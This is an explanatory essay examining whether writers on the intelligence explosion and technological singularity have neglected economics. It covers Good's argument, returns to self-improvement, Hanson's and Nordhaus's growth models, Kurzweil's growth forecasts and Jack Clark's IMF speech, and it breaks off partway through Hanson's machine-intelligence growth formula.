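# Economics in the intelligence explosion debate: whether incentives, markets and growth have been neglected

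## The intelligence explosion argument and the economics needed to judge it

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology advances too fast for people to predict or control. The best-known route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become able to improve AI, the improved systems make further improvements, and machine intelligence rapidly passes the human level. The idea dates from the early decades of computing, and mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers did most of the early work on it. Critics often complain that this literature leaves out the economic questions of who pays for better machines, who buys what the machines make, and what slows the process down. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the argument claims and on a few economic ideas that both sides use.

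### Good's argument

Irving John Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In his IBM research lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) suggested that people could set a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which can be laid out in the following steps.

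1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

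The step from 3 to 4 needs a premise that Good did not write down. It concerns returns, or how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. A machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, or take a very long time to do it. Suppose the first machine scores 100, its successor 110, the next 115 and the next 117.5, with each gain half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, without end, but none ever reaches 120. If each machine instead improves on its designer by 10 per cent, the scores run 110, 121, 133 and pass 1,000 at the twenty-fifth successor. Step 3 is true in both cases, but only the second looks anything like an explosion.

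Later writers stated the premise openly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, did so in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which supports his work. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. For an explosion, each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers 0.9 of another, a single improvement leads to ten in all, counting itself, and the process dies out. At 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky made the returns on reinvested intelligence the central open question. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) report a related condition from the philosopher David Chalmers, that the makers of the first machine must have built it by an "extendible method", one that they or the machine can easily improve to yield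 more intelligent systems. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's sentence and reply that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the process.

Good did have views about returns, which he expressed as guesses about cost. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would probably cost many times as much, but a further "small percentage increase in cost" would produce a baby Newton or better. He thus placed most of the difficulty and expense before the level of ordinary human intelligence. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He also wrote in a note that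 a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, much as firms and countries can be too large, and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the subject through the mathematician John von Neumann. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the word. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. The word has since covered at least three ideas, which bear on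 economics in different ways.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is associated with the use of "singularity" to mean steady exponential progress. According to Bostrom's (2009) summary, Kurzweil extends exponential trends in several high-technology fields to a singularity before the middle of this century. The evidence consists of trend lines, which don't have to change for the forecast to come true.

Good had a self-improving machine in mind, and Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the book *Superintelligence* (2014), took the idea up from him. On this view the trend does change, because the designers change. Yudkowsky pointed out the conflict in his 2007 essay. Anyone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 is assuming that the new designers work at the old pace. He also treated Vinge's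 emphasis on unpredictability as a thesis separate from both.

The third meaning is a jump in economic growth. The economist Robin Hanson set it out in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). On the estimates he used, world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and now doubles about every 15. He calls that transition a singularity and argues that another could follow once machines can replace human labour. In his account, machines that match people at most important mental tasks, without surpassing them, would seem to be enough, since firms could copy such workers far faster than families can raise and educate new ones. The Yale economist William Nordhaus has studied the same kind of event as an "economic singularity", and many economists now call it "explosive growth", often defined as growth of 30 per cent a year or more.

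Self-improving AI and a jump in economic growth could each happen without the other. AI systems might become very good at AI research while most of the economy carries on as before, a case that Cunningham and colleagues model. Or millions of cheap human-level AI workers might multiply output without an intelligence explosion. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky likewise treats an intelligence explosion and an economic speed-up as separate theses, so an objection to one is not necessarily an objection to the other.

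### The economic terms

A production function is a rule that gives the output for any combination of inputs. In an imaginary laboratory, the number of useful discoveries each month equals the square root of the product of the number of researchers and the number of computer clusters. With nine researchers and four clusters, the laboratory makes √36, or six, discoveries a month. Doubling both inputs doubles the output to twelve.

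An elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to another, in percentages. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed:

elasticity of Y with respect to X = (% change in Y) ÷ (% change in X)

For a power function, Y = Xᵃ, the elasticity is the exponent a. A square root is a power of one half, so in the imaginary laboratory, adding 1 per cent more researchers yields about 0.5 per cent more discoveries.

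Diminishing returns set in when equal additions to an input bring smaller and smaller gains. With the same four clusters, nine extra researchers raise the laboratory's output from 6 to about 8.5 discoveries a month, and another nine raise it only to about 10.4. Hanson gives the everyday example of personal computers, whose power for their price doubled every couple of years. People typing documents noticed only a small improvement each time, because the chip is one part among many. A fixed supply of other inputs is only one source of diminishing returns. Research can also slow because people find the easy ideas first, so the hundredth discovery takes more work than the tenth even when every input grows in step. This second source bears most directly on Good's missing premise. Hanson argues that economic growth also has an opposite effect, because a larger economy can explore more innovations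 at once.

Two inputs are substitutes when one can take the other's place, and complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. If an AI system does the same research as a person, nine people and four systems amount to thirteen researchers. But if each experiment needs one researcher and one cluster, nine researchers with four clusters can run only four experiments, and so can a hundred researchers. Economists place cases on a scale called the elasticity of substitution, which runs from zero in the second example to infinity in the first. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input is a bottleneck, meaning that it limits output however abundant the other inputs become.

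Hanson stresses that complements and substitutes can exist in the same economy. Tasks mostly complement one another, but a machine and a person may be substitutes for any single task. When factories began to mass-produce cars in the 1920s, the wages of machinists and car designers rose because more money depended on their work, while the wages of saddle makers and stable hands fell.

Investment means spending now to have more later, and the rate of return is the yearly gain as a share of the amount spent. If a firm spends $100 million on a system that brings in $12 million every year after running costs, the return is 12 per cent. The project is worth doing if the firm can borrow at 8 per cent and a mistake if it must pay 15. The machine is the same in both cases, so price matters as much as ability. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online seminar on Bostrom's book, points out that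 "human-level AI" can mean a machine that does a person's work at any price or one that does it for what a person would cost, and that the two would have quite different immediate social effects.

By 1965, Good had encountered a version of this point from the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who objected that a machine with human intelligence was not worth building because people can already produce human brains by having children. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. Three years earlier, he had guessed at the cost of the whole enterprise and said it would be "cheap at the price", even though he considered his estimate high.

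### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Writers use "explosion" for two kinds of growth that look alike at first but very different later. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, while in hyperbolic growth each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed fraction. In the table, the first doubling takes ten years in both cases, and each later doubling in the hyperbolic case takes half as long as the one before.

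| Doubling | Size (start = 1) | Exponential: years for this doubling | Exponential: years elapsed | Hyperbolic: years for this doubling | Hyperbolic: years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | 4 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 3rd | 8 | 10 | 30 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 4th | 16 | 10 | 40 | 1.25 | 18.75 |
| 5th | 32 | 10 | 50 | 0.625 | 19.375 |
| 10th | 1,024 | 10 | 100 | 0.02 (about a week) | 19.98 |

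The exponential series can go on forever and is finite at every date. The hyperbolic series completes infinitely many doublings in twenty years, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to 20. In general, if the first doubling takes T years and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, the total is T ÷ (1 − r) years. If each doubling time shrinks by a tenth instead of a half, the total is still finite, but it rises to 100 years.

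When each doubling takes half as long as the one before, starting with ten years, the size after t years is 20 ÷ (20 − t). The yearly growth rate is the size divided by 20, so it rises from 5 per cent at the start to 20 per cent in year 15 and 100 per cent in year 19. This growth is called hyperbolic, and its rate rises with size. In exponential growth the rate stays the same at every size, and in a third pattern it falls as size increases. The hyperbolic formula gives an infinite size at year 20, but nothing physical becomes infinite, so something outside the formula must intervene by then. Yudkowsky's version allows for this, because the ascent he describes runs until it meets physical limits.

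The three meanings of "singularity" fit these shapes differently. Kurzweil's trends, as Yudkowsky describes them, are typically exponential. Hanson's history is a series of exponentials, each with a fixed doubling time and a sudden switch to the next. Growth from a self-improving machine may be hyperbolic, depending on returns, but authors disagree about what counts as an "intelligence explosion". Good used "explosive" loosely in 1962, to mean far faster than had ever occurred before in any science. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* applies the term to rapid and accelerating AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker case in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Such an acceleration can be brief,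 ending when progress hits a bottleneck. An author who denies an intelligence explosion in their strict sense may therefore still expect one in Forethought's.

### Economic-incentive arguments

Good's first three steps concern what a machine could do. They don't cover whether anyone will build it and then pay for the next one. An economic-incentive argument is about what people or firms will pay for, invest in or build, given the costs and rewards they face. One such argument is that profit will drive AI forward, because a firm with a better system can undercut its rivals or sell what they cannot, so each firm keeps paying for the next improvement. An opposing argument is that a lack of customers will stop it, because workers replaced by machines lose the wages they would have spent on the product.

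## The claim that singularity writers disregard economics

Critics who say that singularity writers disregard economics may mean that the writers never discuss it, that they mention it without working out how it would operate, or that they work it out and get it wrong. Each charge needs its own evidence. A single chapter on investment refutes the first charge but not the other two. A failed forecast supports the third, but only against a writer who made one, and that writer can't also be accused of never discussing economics.

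### Silence

William Nordhaus is probably the most eminent economist to say that singularity writers leave out economic analysis. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) retold the argument that ever cheaper computing leads to machines with human intelligence and then to superintelligence, and remarked that the standard discussion in computer science "has no explicit economic analysis". But he added that the hypothesis rests on implicit economic assumptions, and he wrote the paper partly to make them explicit. In his analysis, the crucial assumption is that information can replace labour, energy and materials.

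Nordhaus also found an early exception. Herbert Simon, a computing pioneer and leading economist, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a man can do "in our time", but he expected productivity to keep rising without much acceleration. Nordhaus doubts that both predictions could come true, since machines that did everything people do would probably make productivity accelerate greatly.

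*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, reviews the people Kurzweil thanks in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). It finds scientists and business people but, "as far as I can tell, not a single economist". Acknowledgements show who helped with a book, but little about what its author had read or what the book contains. Kurzweil did argue that AI and information technology would radically increase economic activity, and the essayist knows of nobody in his generation of public intellectuals who argued this earlier.

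An exchange from December 2004 comes closer to showing neglect, because the complaint came from someone working on AI. Justin Corwin posted an essay on AI's economic impact to SL4, a mailing list for discussing the singularity. Investors kept asking what AI would be good for, and he thought AI projects lacked money and staff partly because nobody had done, or at least publicised, the analysis needed to answer them.

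Corwin considered a conservative estimate nearly impossible, because it presupposed that AI would affect the economy before it transformed everything else, that its development would stay stable long enough for people to value the products, and that the developers would keep control of their invention despite governments, rival projects and piracy. If these conditions held, he expected AI to take over decisions that were too general or too costly for ordinary software but too simple to need a person, and he expected the range of such decisions to widen in both directions.

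Yudkowsky (2004) replied on the same list that investors ask "the wrong questions". He cared more about whether someone would build a safe AI before someone else threw together a self-improving one. He also objected on economic grounds that Corwin had left out recursive self-improvement. He argued that AI's makers might enjoy a profitable decade if it improved only as fast as people could build better computers, but not if it crossed a threshold and began to improve itself. In one of his examples, an AI at the threshold earns a billion dollars, the company's directors buy it a new supercomputer, and the intelligence explosion follows.

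Yudkowsky thus relied on an economic incentive, the reinvestment of profit, to drive the explosion, but treated commercial returns as a distraction from planning for it. He did not ask what investors would need to expect before they funded the research that reaches the threshold. In 2013 he devoted a paper to the returns to reinvested intelligence, so the charge of neglect fits his 2004 position much better than his later one.

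### Economics without a mechanism

Hanson (1998) made the milder complaint that enthusiasts invoke economic growth without explaining it almost two decades before Nordhaus. His paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, appeared in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, so he was addressing enthusiasts more than economists. He observed that world population had been doubling about every 70 years, consumption per person every 35, scientific progress every 15 and computing power every two. Many people had speculated that economic growth would soon match the pace of computing.

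He suspected that the idea came from a loose notion that most of the economy is basically computation and communication. This overlooks the slower processes that computing depends on and the diminishing returns to computing itself. For example, computer hardware may get cheaper very quickly, but the cost of training professionals who understand both computers and the business that uses them cannot fall nearly as fast. Even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would change little in the short term, because consumers pay mostly for transporting it.

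Hanson did not rule out very fast growth, but he asked anyone who expected a particular technology to cause it to explain, "in standard economic terminology", why that technology would meet the necessary conditions. The hardest condition to meet is that the technology must greatly raise the return on the worst project in which anyone in the world still invests. A technology that improves only a few kinds of equipment or skill cannot do that. An enthusiast could meet Hanson's demand without equations, but would have to go through the inputs to production and explain why none of them would hold back the rest.

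Kurzweil's economics falls short of this standard. The FAI essayist reconstructs the argument of *The Singularity Is Near* in three steps:

1. Incomes grow mainly because each hour of labour produces more.
2. Each hour produces more mainly because technology improves.
3. People do AI research, so an AI that can do whatever people do can also improve itself, and technology then improves faster and faster.

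The first two steps are fairly conventional. The essayist calls the second undeniable, provided that "technology" includes better organisation and institutions. The problem is the step from better computers to more output per hour, which Kurzweil treats as straightforward. Many new technologies seem to lower productivity at first. The information technologies of the 1970s and 1980s made little visible difference to US output until the 1990s at the earliest, a delay that economists call the Solow paradox. Kurzweil also often doesn't say whether he means growth in total output, output per person or output per hour. The 2005 book takes its numbers from World Bank forecasts, which were high because China and India were catching up with richer countries. Nordhaus writes that "the economy does not run on bits alone", so even a very large fall in the cost of computing need not raise overall growth.

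In a 2026 letter to shareholders, the leaders of Stripe, a payments company, said they had decided to treat 1 January as the start of the singularity. They had seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", including a huge increase in the rate at which people start new firms. *The silicon god delusion* quotes the letter and objects to its "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty". Economists do at least measure the number of new firms. But it could also jump because starting a company had become cheaper or because people had lost their jobs, so the number alone is not enough to distinguish a singularity from a boom in start-ups.

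### Kurzweil's growth forecast and its test

Kurzweil did once put a figure on growth, in the January 2001 version of his essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns". He noted that the US Federal Reserve and other policymakers regarded 3.5 per cent a year as the fastest the economy could grow without inflation. He wrote that the economy "wants" to grow faster and could safely achieve a full 3.5 per cent in less than a year, and added that growth had recently exceeded 5 per cent.

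The FAI essayist took this to mean that growth should have been at least 3.5 per cent from about 2002 onwards, and compared that with US data up to 2024. In those 23 years, growth after inflation exceeded 3.5 per cent only twice, in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic recession. Kurzweil had also expected recessions to be shallow and short, because better information would reduce mistakes such as overstocking. About seven years later, the United States entered what was then its deepest recession since the Great Depression. Kurzweil left the growth paragraph out of later reprints.

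The essayist's test is somewhat stricter than Kurzweil's passage. Kurzweil described what the economy was capable of and set no date, but the essayist turned his remark into a minimum for every year. Still, Kurzweil also wrote that the underlying long-term growth rate would "continue at a double exponential rate". On any reading of that phrase, growth should have risen over two decades, and it did not. This is strong evidence against the assumption that exponential progress in computing leads to faster economic growth. It is much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because no machine in those years could replace the people doing AI research.

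In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil conceded that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, but attributed the slowdown to how output is measured. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what people pay for, and many information products are free or very cheap. The IBM computer he used as a student at MIT added about $3.1 million to GDP in 1963. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars.

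To estimate the missing value, he priced people's time. He argued that someone who could earn $20 by mowing a neighbour's lawn but spends the time on TikTok must get at least $20 of value from it. For 2020, he assumed that the 72 per cent of 258 million American adults who used social media spent 35 minutes a day on Facebook. That comes to just under 40 billion hours in the year, worth $287 billion at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. His estimate for all social media was more than $1 trillion a year, compared with about $36 billion in advertising revenue that GDP includes.

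Economists agree that people can get more value from a product than they pay for it, and they call the difference consumer surplus. The FAI essayist doubts that academic economists take Kurzweil's way of measuring it seriously. An hour on Facebook also replaces other cheap pleasures, such as television or conversation, so the gain must be less than the full value of the hour. Even the full $1 trillion is too small to make the forecast correct. US output was about $21 trillion in 2019, so counting the trillion would raise it by about 5 per cent. Over the fifteen years after Facebook began in 2004, that would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of roughly 2 per cent.

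The essayist prefers a simpler explanation, that each tenfold improvement in computing is worth less to people than the one before, so they will pay less for it. Better entertainment may even reduce output. The essayist cites Aguiar and colleagues (2021), whose findings suggest that improvements in video games and other recreational computing led young men to work less.

Kurzweil's reply is also a problem for people who hope that AI will pay off government debt. Arnold Kling, who coined the word "Kurzweilomics", argued more than two decades ago that economic growth might make the American debts of the time look trivial by 2040. But governments cannot easily tax what people get for free. If most of AI's benefits come as free services, people could be much better off while the debt remained as hard to repay as before.

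Newer forecasts are bolder and easier to check. Elon Musk has predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon guessed that US growth would exceed 5 per cent in 2027. The FAI essayist fitted a simple textbook model to quarterly US growth from the end of 2020 to 2025, and calculated the range in which growth should fall 99 times out of 100 if the old pattern continued. Even one quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 per cent would fall outside that range and be strong evidence that the pattern had changed. A quarter at 5 per cent would fall inside it, so Roon could be right even if the old pattern continued.

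The model uses only about twenty quarters, and the pandemic rebound distorts some of them, so the exact width of the range is not very reliable. Musk's window of 12 to 18 months ends in mid-2027, counting from the essay's publication in January 2026.

### The reverse charge

Nordhaus also criticized his own profession, finding that macroeconomists had written a good deal about robots but "remarkably little" about the singularity, and that their standard models assumed steady growth. He listed several papers on automation, including work by Joseph Zeira and by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, and noted that none produced a singularity. He warned that his account of the computer scientists' argument was "likely to resemble science fiction" to readers with a background mainly in economics.

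Economists have known how to model a singularity since the 1980s. In some growth models, people produce knowledge much as they produce other goods, and if inventive effort has increasing returns, the growth rate tends to infinity. According to Nordhaus, researchers who test growth theories against data did not take this possibility seriously, because productivity growth had not accelerated in recent years and they found it implausible that research would escape diminishing returns.

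Wim Naudé, an economist at RWTH Aachen University, renewed the complaint in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where he named the singularity as one of three topics that economists had neglected. The other two were the risk that AI might destroy humanity and the use of economic ideas about rational choice in designing AI with human values. He quoted Nordhaus and a 2020 survey by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, in which they concluded that economists of AI were concerned mainly with labour markets and had given "little direct attention" to a radical change in growth.

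Naudé did not expect a singularity soon. He called it "still science fiction", but thought this should not deter economists, since "it does not deter philosophers". One reason for his doubt was that AI systems performed well only in narrow, simple settings. General-purpose systems have greatly weakened that reason since his paper appeared in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Some AI safety researchers make the harsher accusation that training in economics makes people worse at thinking about advanced AI. Economists learn one set of intuitions for labour and another for capital. When a population grows, they expect demand to grow along with the supply of workers, and firms to find cheaper ways of making things as they make more of them. When machines get cheaper, they expect firms to buy more of them and workers to move to other tasks. An AI that could do everything a person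 does, including starting companies, would fit both descriptions, because firms could manufacture it like a machine and it could find new work for itself like a person. These researchers argue that many economists apply only the intuitions about capital, and so expect a repeat of earlier automation.

Defenders of economics reply that the discipline already has a concept, human capital, that crosses the line between labour and capital by treating skills as something people invest in. If some economists forget this, they say, the mistake is theirs and not a flaw in the subject. Defenders also point out that most academics in any field doubt that superintelligence will arrive in the next decade, so economists' doubts may have little to do with their training. Critics answer that academics should not ignore superintelligence just because it may be far off, since they readily study what climate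 change may do by 2100.

A more difficult objection is that a growing population of AIs might not create demand as a growing human population does. People buy films and meals for their own sake, and it is not obvious that AI systems would want anything in that way. The accusers reply that an AI could spend its earnings on an ambitious project such as curing cancer, as some rich people spend theirs on rockets. But if people own the AI, they decide what it buys, and a company's shareholders will not pay for rockets unless they expect a profit.

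Economists have also begun to supply the missing analysis. In 2026 slides for the Bank of England, Korinek, who co-wrote the survey that Naudé quoted, described recursive self-improvement as a stage at which AI models can train even better successors. He called it a possible tipping point for accelerating progress and listed the singularity among the concepts that may soon follow.

Another response to both charges is that they treat two subjects as one. On this view, the technological singularity concerns machine intelligence, while the economic singularity concerns growth, which economists can debate without outside help and most of them regard with scepticism. A critic of the intelligence explosion would then not need to discuss growth models. Opponents reply that the subjects inevitably overlap, because economists consider innovation the main cause of long-run growth. Even if the two events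 can happen separately, predicting whether research will speed up requires asking how much more each additional researcher, human or artificial, would discover, and that question arises in both debates.

### Jack Clark at the IMF

By late 2026, prominent people in the AI industry were telling economists directly that the singularity had begun. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reported in Fortune magazine that Silicon Valley's leaders believe the world has reached a turning point where AI drives change faster than people can keep up. On 17 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had taken that message to the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok, where he gave the Per Jacobsson lecture. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, the newsletter issue containing his speech, explained that he wanted to tell an audience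 of economists, bankers and policymakers to expect "significant, rapid change". He considered it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity".

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* describes Clark's mechanism for this growth as a loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these make better AI possible. Companies and governments could run many AI researchers at once instead of waiting years or decades to train more people.

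Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, gives a figure of $44 trillion for US GDP by 2030, compared with just over $30 trillion now. It attributes the figure to an internal Anthropic model and says that it holds only under certain conditions. Clark admitted that it "sounds very outlandish". According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic's economists were modelling an extreme scenario, so the figure shouldn't be read as the company's central forecast.

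The scenario implies that GDP would rise from $30.77 trillion, which Asianet Newsable gives as the current figure, to $44 trillion in four years. That is an increase of 43 per cent, or about 9.4 per cent a year. Real growth would be lower if the $44 trillion includes inflation. Growth of 9.4 per cent would be extraordinary for the United States, but it is less than a third of the 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth. If growth stayed at that rate, it would be exponential and not hyperbolic, so the economy could reach $44 trillion without an economic singularity in that sense.

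The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, had given a much smaller figure shortly before the meetings. Infobae's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026) reports her saying that AI could add up to half a percentage point a year to world growth if countries handle it well. After four years, that would leave world output about 2 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. The two estimates are not directly comparable, since hers covers the whole world and his covers one rich country in an extreme case, but differences in coverage alone can hardly explain so large a gap.

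Clark told his audience that the $44 trillion figure assumed AI would keep improving, and that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions. This second point states a condition for the growth, but Hanson demanded reasons to expect such conditions to hold. Whether the scenario supplies those reasons depends on how Anthropic's economists treated the parts of the economy that AI does not speed up.

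## The incentive to invest: returns on capital and customers for the output

When Hanson demanded an explanation in standard economic terms, he included a list of conditions derived from a small model of saving and investment. The model comes from his 1998 paper, which uses conventional economics, although *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* lists it as non-academic work. The paper shows what return people would need before they paid for very fast growth. In 2009, the software entrepreneur Martin Ford developed the opposing argument that a lack of customers would stop investment in better machines.

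### Saving, returns and growth

Hanson uses "capital" for anything that helps to make products, so both a musician's skill and a concert hall count. People can use capital to make things to consume or to make more capital, and Hanson models how they divide it between these uses.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| g | Yearly growth of world consumption per person | 2% |
| n | Yearly growth of world population | 1.4% |
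| p | Discount rate: how much less people value a benefit for each year they wait | 3% |
| a | Risk aversion: how fast an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer | 1 |
| r | Yearly return that investors receive, after inflation | 5% |
| i | Share of the total return that goes to the investor | 50% |
| A | Total yearly return on invested capital, including benefits to others | 10% |
| s | Savings: the share of capital that goes into making more capital | 34% |

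Three equations connect these quantities. The first describes savers:

r = p + a·g

People who expect to be richer next year value an extra dollar next year less than an extra dollar now. They will put off spending only if the return makes up for their impatience (p) and their growing wealth (a·g), a link between interest and growth that economists call the Ramsey rule. Here g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and a is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people have more to spend. When a is 1, having 1 per cent more to spend makes an extra dollar worth about 1 per cent less. With impatience at 3 per cent and expected growth at 2 per cent, savers in 1995 therefore wanted a return of 5 per cent. If they had expected growth of 30 per cent a year, they would have wanted 33 per cent, which is why some economists look for signs of an approaching singularity in market interest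 rates.

The second equation gives the investors' share:

r = i·A

A firm that pays for an invention rarely keeps all the benefit, because rivals copy the invention and customers get some consumer surplus. If investors keep half of a 10 per cent return, they receive 5 per cent.

The third is a matter of accounting:

g + n = s·A

Total consumption grows at a rate equal to the share of capital reinvested multiplied by the return on that capital. In 1995 this was 34 per cent of 10 per cent, or 3.4 per cent, which equals 2 per cent growth per person plus 1.4 per cent population growth.

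The 1995 figures fit together because Hanson calculated some of them from the others. He took g and n from historical data, used standard values for p and a, and set i to one half "somewhat arbitrarily". The equations then determine r, A and s, so the agreement is no evidence that the model is right.

The model is more useful for asking what would have to change. Together, the equations give the total return that projects must offer before people will save a given share:

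A = (p − a·n) ÷ (i − a·s)

For 1995 this is 1.6 per cent divided by 0.16, or 10 per cent. As savings approach the investors' share, the denominator approaches zero and the required return rises sharply. With the other 1995 values unchanged, the results are as follows.

| Savings (s) | Total return needed (A) | Investors' return (r) | Growth per person (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
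| 40% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 45% | 32% | 16% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 80% | 77% |

Explosive growth of 30 per cent a year would require a saving rate of about 47 per cent and a total return on projects of about 63 per cent. Hanson's appendix mislabels s·(p − n) ÷ (i − a·s) as growth per person. With the 1995 values, the formula gives 3.4 per cent, which is total growth, g + n. His conclusions don't depend on the difference.

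With a equal to 1, Hanson's conditions for an economic singularity are:

1. Investment projects must, on balance, benefit people who did not invest in them. In symbols, i must be below 1.
2. Savings must be close to the investors' share of the return, so that s is nearly equal to i.
3. The expected return on the worst project that anyone funds must become very large.

Savers would meet the savings condition without trying, even though it looks like an unlikely coincidence. If technology offers enough very profitable projects, people save more until s is just below i, and after that they hardly save any more, however high the return. The condition on the return from the worst project is harder to meet.

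Hanson also used the model to calculate savings as a fraction of the investors' share, which rose from 13 per cent in 1750 to 34 per cent in 1825, 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995. Extending the trend, he forecast that the fraction would near 100 per cent around 2150, when very fast growth would become possible. The evidence for this date is weak. Nobody observed these savings rates; they equal total growth divided by r, and r itself comes from growth, so the trend restates the historical rise in growth rates. The 1750 figure also rests on data from two countries and a growth estimate that Hanson calls "very crude".

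### The worst project and the race to be first

Suppose there are five possible projects that would return 40, 20, 10, 6 and 5 per cent to investors. If savers want 5 per cent, all five get funded, and the worst one determines what people earn on an additional dollar. If a new technology raises the best project's return from 40 to 400 per cent, the next dollar still earns 5 per cent at most, so people have no reason to save more. If the technology instead raises every return tenfold, even the worst project returns 50 per cent, and saving more becomes very attractive.

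Hanson argues that the 400 per cent project would not enrich its backers enough to make growth take off, because competition uses up the excess return. Hardly anyone owns the long-term right to carry out a particular kind of project. Microsoft's position in personal computer operating systems gave it many attractive investments, but that position was once open to competition, and firms competed harder for it because they could see its value. Similarly, one studio may have the right to make the next Batman film, but anyone could have tried to create a popular film series.

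Suppose a project would return 5 per cent a year if a firm started it today, and 20 per cent if everyone waited ten years for cheaper components and a bigger market. But a firm that waits will lose the project to a rival, so someone starts as soon as the expected return reaches 5 per cent, and the gain from waiting disappears. Hanson argues that an expected technology that greatly improves a moderate number of projects may have no effect on growth or rates of return.

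This conclusion is too strong if some firms can keep rivals out for a long time, for example with patents or trade secrets. Hanson says that such lasting property rights have the same effect in his model as lowering the investors' share. The race leaves investors with ordinary profits, but it also brings the invention forward. A single owner with no rivals might wait until advanced AI was cheap to develop, whereas competing firms will pay for it as soon as they expect to break even.

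### Machines that replace labour

In 1998 Hanson found it hard to see how any single technology could improve almost every kind of investment. By September of that year he had a candidate in machines that could replace human workers. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) told an online mailing list that he had done some formal analysis of such machines and that they could easily raise growth tenfold or more.

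His IEEE Spectrum article explains why labour differs from other inputs. Energy, transport, mining and farming each account for only a few per cent of a rich country's economy. Even radical nanotechnology would only reduce the capital costs of manufacturing, which made up less than 10 per cent of US output. Wages, by contrast, made up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and much of the remaining third was indirect payment for work, such as the early efforts of entrepreneurs. Every project employs people, so cheaper labour helps even the worst one.

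A one-time fall in labour costs would still not raise returns enough for explosive growth. A project might cost $100 million, including $67 million in wages, and earn $5 million a year. If machines did the same work for a tenth of the wages, the cost would fall to about $40 million and the return would rise from 5 to 12.6 per cent, assuming competition did not push down the price of the product. Explosive growth requires a far higher return, so the machines would have to keep getting cheaper and help to make more machines.

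In 2001 Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out this case. Output depends on labour, computers, other capital and the general level of technology. A machine clever enough to do a person's job simply counts as more labour. At first such machines cost too much and nobody makes them. When computers become cheap enough, firms start buying artificial workers, and the workforce can then grow as fast as firms can pay for it. The rate of growth is:

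growth = (technology growth + labour share × population growth + computer share × yearly fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − share of other capital − computer share)

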